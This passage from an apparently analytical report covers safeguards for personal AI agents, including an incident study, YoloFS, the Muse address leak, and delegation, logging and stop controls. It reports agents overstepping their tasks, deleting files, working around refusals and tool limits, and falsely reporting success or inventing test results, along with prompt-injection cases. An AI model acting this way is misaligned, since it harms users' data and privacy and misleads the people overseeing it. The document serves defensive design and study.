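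The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer.

| Suggested measure | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 27% | A GitHub token that can only propose code changes |
| Isolation | 17% | A container with read-only access |
| Monitoring | 14% | A record of what the agent actually did |
| Care with skills | 12% | Writing one's own instead of downloading them |
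| Credential management | 10% | Separate credentials for each service |
| Human approval | 10% | Confirmation before any change |
| Network limits | 10% | No public access to the control page |

Least privilege and isolation, which limit the agent before it starts, make up 44% of the suggestions, more than four times the share for human approval. This agrees with the experiments in which people approved most dangerous requests. But the shares measure only how popular the advice is, and nobody tested whether the people who followed it suffered less harm. Much of the advice is standard security practice that predates agents. One commenter asked the agent to confirm its changes first, as Yue had done.

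### How researchers studied 290 reports of file damage

The largest collection of incidents concerns coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approval. Of the reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

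Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. The other 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers first worked through 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Agents overwrote or altered files in 44% of the 207 incidents and attacks, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where reports covered recovery, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

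In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. A user who relies on the agent's final message may therefore miss the damage.

### Causes of the damage

The researchers traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user's review. One report can have several causes, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 290.

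| Cause | Reports | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose the wrong action | 130 | Deleting files it was asked to archive | Holding changes until the user has seen them |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | An instruction dropped out of a long session | The same rule in software outside the model |
| Prompt injection | 21 | A web page caused a leak of secrets | No access to the secrets |
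| A safeguard failed | 147 | The agent used a shell command to read a file that its reading tool couldn't open | A limit on the file itself, whatever the command |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 | A user switched off delete protection for one job and later lost 90% of a project | A narrow exception that expires |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 | The agent ran with no prompts at all | Limits that work without prompts |
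| The approval request was uninformative | 31 | A complex one-line command was hard to interpret | A prompt that names the files affected |

User review contributed to 105 reports. Six of these involved both automatic approval and an uninformative request, which is why the last two rows add up to 111.

Human approval would probably have prevented some but not all of the incidents in the 80 reports, especially those where the command plainly deleted a whole drive. But these users had switched the prompts off, typically to avoid answering hundreds in a session, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved dangerous commands even when they saw a prompt. A default that asks about everything would have given the same users the same reason to switch the prompts off.

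Prompt injection appears in only 7% of the reports, while the model's own wrong actions appear in 45%. A default that guards only against attackers would miss many of the reported problems. The true share of attacks may be higher, because users usually notice a lost folder but may not notice a leaked password. In 8% of the reports that record whether the affected person found out, the person never did, and security researchers uncovered the problem.

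### A file system that holds changes back

The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It works in three ways:

- It holds every change in a separate area. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the user's files stay as they were until she accepts the result. The agent can't accept it for her.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot.
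- It asks the user when the agent first tries to reach a file that no rule covers. The request names the file, and she can turn her answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder.

The third part is needed because nobody can undo a leak. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The build command looks routine, so YoloFS lets it run, but it pauses and prompts the user when the component tries to read her private login key. If she refuses, the key stays secret. Any file changes the component made are still in the holding area, where she or the agent can discard them.

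To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting tool also deleted documents. They also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, and counted how often the user had to step in.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User actions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid 8, and 3 remained for the user to reject | 99% | 0.4 |
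| Claude Code | 10 damaged files, 1 asked the user | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | All 11 asked the user | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 damaged files, 1 asked the user | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 9 damaged files, 2 didn't run the command | 75% | 2.2 |

Claude Code provides the fairest comparison, because the model was the same with and without YoloFS. Seeing a command's effects let the agent catch damage that it hadn't predicted from the command's name. Codex stopped to ask each time, but its request showed only the command, not the files at risk, so the researchers didn't count this as success.

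In the three tasks that the agent didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The files were still safe in the holding area, but only a user who noticed the deletion in the final review would have kept them. No person took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many users would notice. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A long list of changes at the end of a day's work could cause the same fatigue as a long series of prompts.

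As a default, holding changes back has an advantage over asking first, because it requires little effort from the user until the end and still lets her reverse a mistake. But it wouldn't have protected Yue's inbox, because YoloFS covers files on the computer and not messages on a mail server.

### What practitioners saw their agents do

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, conducted between June and August 2026, and on a later survey of 115 practitioners. Several interviewees had seen an agent do more than they asked without exceeding its permissions. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another had given an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the project description.

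Limiting the agent's access to the single project would have prevented the first case but not the second, because there the agent created the unwanted files where it was supposed to work. For that kind of overreach, the user needs to see the changes before they become final or be able to undo them.

A third practitioner refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way. But a person who refuses to let an agent open her password file may mean that it shouldn't use her passwords at all, while the software records only the refusal to open the file. She could express the broader refusal through a rule about the data, but not by approving or refusing each action.

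The survey also suggests that such people would like limits on agents so that less depends on their own attention. Most respondents (82.2%) said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 56.1% wanted finer controls over what agents can access. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the true figures are probably worse.

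The researchers had planned to ask the survey group about unexpected behaviour, but dropped the question because the fixed answers seemed too restrictive. The accounts of overreach therefore come only from the interviews. They show that agents can exceed their task while staying within their permissions, but cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Muse and the home address

In September 2026, Meta had just launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers that runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and works in the user's apps. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was standing outside his home late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a sale, given out his address and arranged a pickup,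 and when the buyer arrived, it sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

Meta had promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access the agent gets. According to SiliconANGLE, software outside the agent compares each action with the policies the user has authorised. If no policy covers the action, the user is asked to approve it; otherwise it goes ahead. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta responded to the incident by saying that Muse usually asks for permission. Meta was still investigating when *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used one that Robb had already given.

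The right remedy depends on what Robb had approved. If Muse acted without authority, the default was sound and the software failed to apply it. If Robb had approved something as broad as "handle the sale", the software worked but the permission was too broad, much like the rules in Yan's experiment. In that case, requiring separate approval before the agent gives anyone a home address would have addressed the problem, provided the request named the address and the recipient.

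Running Muse on its own computer didn't protect Robb's address, because the agent could still send it in a message. Limiting its access to folders or apps wouldn't have helped either, since selling on Marketplace requires messaging buyers. An automated reviewer might also have allowed the message, because sellers often give buyers an address and only Robb knew whether he wanted a stranger to come to his home that night.

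### What public reports can't measure

None of these sources includes the total number of users or tasks from which the incidents came, so they can't show how common such incidents are. Suppose, for illustration, that five million people used the coding agents in the file-damage study. If one harmed user in 100 wrote a public report that the researchers found, the 158 confirmed incidents would represent 15,800 harmed users, or about 0.3%. If only one in 10,000 did, they would represent 1.58 million, or about 32%.

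Comparisons between products have the same problem. The study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but we can't conclude from this that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or users who are more likely to post on GitHub, where most of the reports came from.

Failures also attract more attention than successes. Yue runs a safety team and Robb reviews gadgets for an audience, so their bad experiences get more publicity than most people's would. Other failures go unnoticed, such as a copied password or a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that nobody checks. The public record may therefore exaggerate or understate the danger.

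For the earlier comparison of open and restricted defaults, incident reports are therefore better evidence of how large a harm is than of how likely it is. They still meet Pattison and colleagues' requirement for evidence of a concrete risk, since one real case is enough to show that an agent can delete an inbox or give away an address.

Most of the people in these records are also software developers. They give agents shell access and long, open-ended jobs, which creates more chances for damage than ordinary use does. But they often keep their work in Git, a system that stores earlier versions, and many of the easy recoveries in the file-damage study depended on it. Someone whose agent overwrites the only copy of a family document has no earlier version to restore unless the device or the agent keeps one by default.

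## The minimum technical infrastructure

Governance infrastructure is the set of technical systems and organisational arrangements that let people identify an agent, limit and record what it does, stop it, and answer for its actions. A sandbox is one part of this infrastructure. Even if an agent runs in a good sandbox, its user may still be unable to find out what it changed, stop it in time or recover her files.

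### What the proposals require

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety. Training a model to behave well is like training drivers. Traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras affect every driver from outside, and agents need an equivalent. Chan and colleagues give these outside systems three functions:

- attribution, which links an action to a particular agent and, where necessary, to a person or company
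- shaping interactions, for example by letting someone review an action and refuse it
- detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and ways to undo what an agent did.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) focus on delegation, a recorded and limited grant of authority from a person to an agent. They want any service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed.

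*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes four layers: a sandbox, a second model that compares each risky tool call with the original task, narrow, expiring tokens for agents that work together, and a log that nobody can rewrite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives each agent an identity and a list of rights, and requires that those rights never widen when one agent passes work to another.

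The table compares these four proposals with DeBardeleben's seven controls. "Partly" means that the proposal has a related but weaker mechanism.

| Component | Chan and colleagues | South and colleagues | Ge | Darapaneni and colleagues | DeBardeleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity separate from the user's | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Limited, expiring delegation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
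| Enforcement point the agent can't edit | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-evident log | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop and revocation | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery of changed data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two proposals most focused on access control, by South and colleagues and by Ge, have no way to recover data. This is a serious omission on a personal device, because agents acting within their permissions caused much of the file damage in the incident reports.

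The proposals also contain components that are more controversial.

| Disputed component | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that judges each action | It can notice a permitted action that doesn't fit the task | It also blocks harmless actions |
| A link from each agent to a legal identity | People harmed by an agent can find someone to answer for it | Users lose anonymity |
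| Certificates that describe an agent's safeguards | Strangers can decide whether to deal with it | Nobody can yet verify many of the claims |
| Separate internet channels for agents | A service can shut out agents during an attack without shutting out people | Agent traffic is hard to tell from other software |

Ge's tests illustrate the first objection. The best judge model that ran on a local computer blocked 98.2% of malicious calls in the Chinese version of the test, but also 9.7% of harmless ones. If one call in 100 were malicious, more than nine in ten of the calls it blocked would be harmless. Darapaneni and colleagues instead rely on limiting the agent's rights, so an agent that never held the right to issue a refund can't issue one, even if no model recognises the attack.

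Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. TRUSTe often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. The certificates that Google may demand from rival assistants on Android could fail in the same way if nobody checks the certifier.

Chan and colleagues don't rank their components, but they point out that some depend on other people adopting them. An agent's identity is useful on the internet only if websites recognise it, whereas a way to refuse or undo actions helps even the first person who installs it. On a single device, an identity is also useful immediately, because the operating system can both issue and check it. Alan Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies are well placed to supply most of these systems. On a laptop, the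 maker of the operating system already controls the accounts, the sandbox and often the backups.

### An identity separate from the user's

Suppose a user asks her agent to file the receipts that arrived by email in March. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward her bank's latest emails to a stranger.

The operating system first starts the agent under a separate account so that it can tell the agent's actions from the user's. Windows does this in the test version of its agent workspace.

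Each running copy of an agent should have its own identity, not just the product as a whole. Chan and colleagues compare this identity to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to tell running programs apart. If one copy is filing receipts while another books a train, the user can give them different access and stop one without stopping the other. When an agent starts helpers, their identities can refer back to that agent's, so that the user can find everything that her request started.

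An identity doesn't restrict anything by itself. If the hidden instruction takes control of the agent, the system still registers the same agent under the same account. Another program could also steal the agent's credentials and use them to act as the agent.

### A limited and expiring delegation

Next, the user grants the agent authority for this task. The record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the receipts task |
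|---|---|
| Granted by | The user |
| Granted to | This running copy of the agent |
| May read | Messages from March that have receipts attached |
| May change | The Receipts folder and its spreadsheet |
| May pass on | Reading the amounts, to a helper with no other access |
| Expires | When the task ends, or after 30 minutes |

South and colleagues build such a record from the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to both and lists what the agent may do. The user signs it digitally, so a service can detect a forged or altered copy. The delegation token also specifies when it expires or where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

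Few people would fill in these fields by hand. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into precise rules, and then correct and approve the result. They recommend basing the rules on resources such as folders, because software can list folders but can't list every operation that "file my receipts" might involve. They acknowledge that a user may miss a subtle mistake in the translation, especially when the rules are long.

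Agents that spend money need tighter permissions. Google's payment protocol for agents ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) adds limits on each transaction and on total spending, along with a credential that works only once. If a shop charges $3 for a copy of a lost receipt, the agent can't pay twice with the same credential, and the limit on total spending stops it from making hundreds of small payments.

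A delegation can limit an agent's access only as narrowly as the service can enforce. Gmail, for example, has no permission that covers only receipts, so it cannot enforce a token that limits an agent to receipts. Something on the user's device has to enforce that limit.

### An enforcement point the agent can't edit

For the receipts task, a small program between the agent and the mailbox could hold the broad Gmail token and search the mail. It would pass the agent only the messages that the delegation covers, without giving it the token. For files, the operating system can enforce the limit by letting the agent's account write only to the Receipts folder.

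When the agent reads the hidden instruction and tries to forward the bank's emails, it fails because the program has not given it those emails and the delegation doesn't include sending mail. The tests of technical limits showed that such checks stop most attacks but can also stop useful work.

The rules have to be stored where the agent can't change them. If the agent runs under the user's account and the rules are in a settings file that account can edit, the agent can give itself more access. The rules and the program that applies them therefore need to belong to a different account from the one the agent runs under. Ge prefers to put isolation in the operating system because hostile text can mislead a model but doesn't affect a check that never interprets language.

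The delay these checks add is not a good reason to leave them out. In Ge's test of all four layers together, checking a typical tool call took about 980 milliseconds, of which about 18 were spent on everything except the second model.

An enforcement point can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. If the agent enters $540 in the spreadsheet instead of $54, or replaces last year's figures with this year's, it stays within its permissions.

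### A tamper-evident log

The log records each attempted action in real time, including those the enforcement point blocked. For the forwarding attempt, it would show which agent made the request, what the agent asked for, which rule blocked it and which message the agent had just read.

The usual way to reveal tampering with a log is to store in each entry a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints, so the latest one also has to be stored somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as the user's phone.

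Darapaneni and colleagues want each handoff between agents to have its own entry recording the access the second agent requested, the access it received and the source of the instruction. A request for a right that no agent in the chain held is a strong sign that the instruction came from outside. But a sentence from an email can look like the user's words once one agent has summarised it for another. They therefore want the text to carry a label showing its origin. They note that neither of the two common standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, includes such a label.

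A log records an agent's actions but does not prevent them. If the agent had sent the bank's emails, the log would show when and to whom, but the stranger would still have them. A log also helps only if somebody reads it, and few people will read hundreds of lines about their receipts. A short alert about refused requests would probably be more useful. Even a log that nobody can rewrite may contain misleading text. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) warns that content from an attacker can distort what an agent records.

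### Stop and revocation

When an alert shows that something is wrong, the user needs both to stop the agent and to revoke its authority. Stopping the agent ends the running program, and revoking its authority makes services refuse its tokens. Neither step is enough alone, because a stopped program may leave behind a token that another program can use, and an agent whose token has been revoked can still work on the files it has open.

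The stop button has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, unlike the chat messages that Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw. The operating system can do this by ending the program directly. It should also end any helpers the agent has started, which is one reason to link their identities to the agent's.

Some stops should be automatic. Darapaneni and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it exceeds a limit on time, money or steps, or repeatedly tries to do things outside its authority. The breaker should save the state of the work when it trips, so that the user can see what went wrong and doesn't have to start again.

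Anyone at the keyboard of a personal device should probably be able to stop an agent, while restarting it with more access should require the owner's password. An intruder could then interrupt the owner's filing but couldn't use the stop control to gain access.

Revoking an agent's access can't undo completed actions, such as sending an email, and may come too late to stop one in progress. If an agent deletes two messages a second and the user takes 30 seconds to reach the stop button, she loses 60 messages. A service that doesn't recheck a token until it expires will also keep accepting it after it has been revoked, so short expiry times matter even where revocation exists.

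### Recovery of changed data

The user stops the agent after it has filed 40 receipts and overwritten part of her spreadsheet. A snapshot taken before the task would let her restore the old version. The snapshot has to be stored where the agent can't access it, or the agent could delete the backup along with the original.

Restoring everything from a snapshot can also destroy good work. If the user edited the same spreadsheet while the agent was running, the restore would erase her changes too. The system can separate the two sets of changes only if it recorded who made each one, which again requires the agent to have its own identity.

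Other services need their own ways to undo an agent's actions. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that every tool with a reversible effect come with a matching action that undoes it. A mail tool, for example, might move messages to the bin instead of deleting them, and offer a command to restore them. They add that whether an action is reversible depends on its effect in the world. A mail program may let a user recall a message, but the recipient may already have read it.

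Chan and colleagues also see a problem of moral hazard. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers have less reason to prevent them, and users have less reason to watch their agents. Someone else may bear the cost, such as a shop that has to reverse orders. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay part of that cost through insurance. The problem is smaller when a user restores her own folder, because nobody else is affected.

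### When one agent hands work to another

The receipts agent could hand the mailbox search to a second agent, which hands each message to a third to read, which hands the amounts to a fourth for the spreadsheet. At each of these three handoffs, the next agent might receive more authority than the task allows, because of a hidden instruction, a misunderstanding or a careless developer.

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how this risk adds up. Suppose each handoff has an 8% chance of widening the authority, and nothing stops the wider authority from reaching the final action. The chance that all three handoffs stay within the original limits is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 77.9%. The chance of an action outside the limits is therefore

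1 − 0.92³ = 22.1%

If each handoff independently has an 8% chance of widening an agent's authority, the chance that this happens at least once in eight handoffs is 48.7%. A check on the final action that blocks 90% of actions relying on widened authority leaves a tenth of that risk. A check at each handoff that blocks 95% of attempts to widen authority reduces the risk per handoff from 8% to 0.4%.

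| Checks | One handoff | Three handoffs | Eight handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 22.1% | 48.7% |
| Final action only, blocking 90% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Every handoff, refusing 95% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.32% |

The percentages for each handoff and check are invented, so the results show how the risk grows and shrinks but not how large it is in practice. In Darapaneni and colleagues' formula, removing one of eight handoffs reduces the unchecked risk from 48.7% to 44.2%, whereas checking the final action reduces it to 4.9%. This doesn't support their conclusion that removing a handoff is worth more than any classifier. For someone with limited time or money, a good check on the final action is the better place to start.

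The calculation assumes that handoffs fail independently of each other, and that the checks do too. One attacker can break both assumptions. If the same hidden instruction misleads either every agent in the chain or none, the unchecked risk stays at 8% however long the chain is. But if every request that gets past the handoff checks also gets past the final check, the risk after eight handoffs is 3.2% instead of 0.32%. Two checks that work in different ways are therefore safer than two copies of the same check.

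None of these checks corrects a misunderstood goal. If each handoff has a 5% chance of garbling the task, 34% of tasks with eight handoffs will have the wrong result, even if every agent stays within its authority. For example, the receipts agent might file order confirmations as receipts without breaking any permission rule.

### An audit of OpenClaw

Ge compared OpenClaw with the four-layer framework by reading its public source code as it stood on 5 March 2026.

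| Layer | What the framework requires | What OpenClaw had | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Isolation by the operating system | An optional container, off by default | Partial |
| Intent check | Fixed checks on tool calls | Written guidance in the model's prompt | None |
| Authority between agents | Narrow, expiring tokens | Nothing | None |
| Log | Entries that nobody can change | An ordinary folder of log files | Partial |

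The guidance is in a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt each time it calls the model. A user can write "never send mail without asking" there, but a hidden instruction in an email can override it.

Ge also found that nothing checked whether a skill's behaviour matched the permissions it declared, and that OpenClaw couldn't limit a skill to one part of its workspace. A skill that needed the project files could therefore also read the agent's stored memories.

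Ge designed the framework and assigned the ratings alone, and another reviewer might draw the line between "partial" and "none" differently. The audit examined code without running attacks. Pirch and colleagues did attack OpenClaw, and they also found that its sandbox was optional and that an attacker could alter its logs. This agreement makes those two findings more reliable for the early 2026 versions. Ge's framework has no layer for stopping an agent or restoring data, so the audit does not rate either.

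### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey of what developers say about their products. It collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products with tools (such as Claude Code), five were browser or device agents, and 13 were for businesses. OpenClaw is not among the 30 listed on the AI Agent Index website.

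| Component | What the documentation of the 30 agents showed |
|---|---|
| Identity | Seven published stable identifiers that websites can check, one signed its web requests, and six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser |
| Enforcement | Nine documented a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Log | Ten gave users detailed records of actions, and 12 offered no monitoring of usage beyond, at most, a notice when users reached a limit |
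| Stop | 20 documented a way to pause or stop, and four ran autonomously without one |

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that a request came from the product, but the signature doesn't help the user's own computer tell the agent's actions from the user's. A detailed record of actions on the screen is also useful, but it isn't tamper-evident unless the developer protects it from changes.

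Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the entries about their products. The researchers also didn't test the agents, so a documented stop button might not work well. Still, buyers have little other information. Someone choosing an agent at the end of 2025 often couldn't learn from public documents whether it had a sandbox.

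Stopping was the best documented of these components, although some business products could not stop one agent without stopping all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than other infrastructure for agents.

### The privacy cost of identity and logs

A complete log of the receipts task shows where the user shops, what she buys and when. If it includes the text of every message the agent opened, it also duplicates part of her mailbox, including what other people wrote to her. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records linked to an agent's identity would help attackers choose valuable targets. The records would also show which websites an agent visits often, so an attacker would know where to hide instructions for it.

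Identity checks can reduce users' privacy. In the design by South and colleagues, a company such as Google confirms who the user and her agent are each time the agent signs in to a service. That company could learn that her agent had contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a debt adviser, even if it never saw the messages. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, so they don't want every agent linked to a legal identity.

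Several designs reduce these costs:

- A local log stays on the user's device and records file names and actions but not the contents of messages. Only the latest fingerprint has to leave the device to reveal tampering.
- Separate pseudonyms give the agent a different identifier at each service, so that two shops can't combine their records. The company that issues the pseudonyms may still be able to connect them.
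- Selective disclosure lets the agent prove one fact, for example that a real person authorised it, without revealing her name. The service can check the proof without contacting a central company each time, but South and colleagues say that renewing and cancelling such credentials on a large scale needs more work.
- A trusted intermediary keeps the user's identity and reveals it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

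*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent only when there is a reason to. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor searches its records for that text to find the account. Users don't have to register their agents in advance or have them show an identity wherever they go. But the vendor has to keep searchable records of what its agents read, which moves the privacy risk to the vendor. The method also can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on its owner's computer, because no vendor has records to search.

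How identifiable an agent needs to be depends on whom it deals with. The receipts agent works with one mailbox and one folder, so an identity that only the user's device recognises and a log that stays on that device are enough. If an agent sells a keyboard to strangers, a buyer it cheats needs a way to reach the seller. A pseudonym that an intermediary can trace would provide one without revealing the seller's identity to everyone who views the listing.

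## Organisational duties and official rules

Technical controls need people to run them. A company can assign someone to read the logs and someone to stop an agent when necessary. On a personal laptop, the owner usually has to do both jobs.

### A small firm's minimum

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) lists 14 things that a small or medium-sized company needs before it deploys an agent. Koch and Wellbrock compiled the list from market studies, research and security guidance, and did not test it in a company. The table groups the 14 items by purpose.

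| Purpose | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| Knowing what is running | A register of agents, with a statement of what each one is for |
| Knowing who answers for it | A business owner and a technical owner |
| Judging the stakes | A classification of the risk and of the data involved |
| Setting limits | Permissions, rules for human approval, and rules for passing a case to a person |
| Watching the work | An audit trail and checks on quality |
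| Dealing with trouble | An incident procedure and an off switch |
| Controlling changes | A procedure for changing the prompts, models, tools and information sources |

The register matters most, because nobody can review the access of an agent they don't know about. Koch and Wellbrock also want a one-page charter for each agent that lists the agent's purpose, data, permitted and forbidden actions, owner and shutdown procedure. The charter for a firm's receipts agent might allow it to read one mailbox and write to one folder, forbid it to send mail, and name the head of accounts as its owner.

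Different people should be responsible for different kinds of failure. Koch and Wellbrock make the business owner accountable for choosing the task and for the quality of the work, the IT owner for connecting the systems, and the security owner for the permissions. In a five-person firm, one person may hold all three roles, leaving nobody else to check their decisions about access.

Change control is easy to neglect because updating the model or the prompt may change an agent's behaviour without changing its permissions. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that a new agent first run in "shadow mode", where it handles real cases alongside staff but can't affect anything outside. A firm could repeat this after a major update. Koch and Wellbrock also warn against using employees as "liability buffers". An employee who has to approve an agent's actions needs enough time and evidence to judge them, and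 the authority to refuse.

To choose a first task, the firm rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on nine qualities and adds them up:

*S* = *F* + *T* + *St* + *D* + *A* + *V* + (6 − *R*) + *E* + *B*

The letters stand for frequency, manual time, how standard the task is, data availability, system access, how easily someone can verify the result, risk, employee acceptance and business value. Koch and Wellbrock call a task with 38 points or more a strong candidate. But a task with the highest possible risk and full marks on everything else scores 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, so risk alone can never rule a task out. They separately list unsuitable starting points, including dismissals and large payments, and a firm should apply that list before scoring any tasks.

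### What a household can do

Most households have no one responsible for IT or security. A household can do part of each duty itself, but the rest needs someone with more knowledge or more control over the software.

| Duty | What a household can realistically do | Who could do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Look through the installed apps and connected accounts | The operating system's maker, by listing every agent and its access in one place |
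| Owner | Agree who looks after each agent on a shared computer | The operating system's maker, by recording which account started it |
| Autonomy level | Keep approval on for payments, messages and deletions | The developer, by starting the agent at a low level |
| Access review | Remove an agent after finishing with it | The operating system's maker, by letting unused permissions expire |
| Incidents | Stop the agent, change passwords, restore a backup | The developer, by supplying a readable record and help with recovery |
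| Changes | Install updates | The developer, by asking again when an update adds new powers |

Even the middle column is optimistic, since more than half the users in the earlier permissions study did not know how to remove a permission. A household with five agents that reviewed each for ten minutes a month would spend ten hours a year on it, which few people will do.

The cloud platform that holds the data shares responsibility for least privilege with the developer and the deployer, because it determines how narrow a grant of access can be, as Gmail does with its scopes. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that no single actor can ensure an agent's security. At home, the deployer's tasks, such as deciding when the agent needs fresh authorisation, tend not to get done.

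For a commercial product, the developer and the platform owner can take over much of that share, although both also profit from heavier use. An open-source agent may have no company behind it. In its case study on OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells users to be "prepared to implement appropriate guardrails themselves". A programmer might be able to do that, but for everyone else, a restricted default handles some of the deployer's work without requiring them to learn how to do it.

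### Permitted autonomy levels

Someone also has to decide how much an agent may do alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil decides this. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a task unaided but must ask first. Reviewers therefore give each agent one grade for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do. The second grade has five levels, shown here with the receipts task.

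| Level | What the agent may do | The receipts task |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | One bounded task when a person calls it | The user tells it to save one attachment. |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give advice, while people take every action | It lists the receipts and the user files them. |
| A3, "eyes on" | Several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard | It files the receipts, and the user can restore the folder. |
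| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of single actions | It files everything and deletes the emails afterwards. |
| A5, "mind off" | Make decisions under policies that people wrote beforehand | It runs the household's accounts and pays the bills. |

Capability is also rated from 1 to 5 and limits the level an agent can receive. An agent at capability level 3 can't receive more than A3. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would answer for it. If it isn't, they choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

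Zheng and colleagues give two examples. The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at A4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but runs at A2 because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment deep in a well.

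The separation is also useful on a personal device, because models improve faster than people gain reasons to trust them. When an update raises an agent's capability from 3 to 4, its permitted level stays the same until somebody decides to raise it. However, Zheng and colleagues assume that the person who called an A1 agent can correct its mistake, which isn't true if the single task was to send a message. They also take their two examples as evidence that the method manages risk effectively, but they report no incident figures and no comparison with systems graded another way.

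### Autonomy certificates

A household can't grade its own AI systems as ExxonMobil does. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would let an outsider do the grading. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

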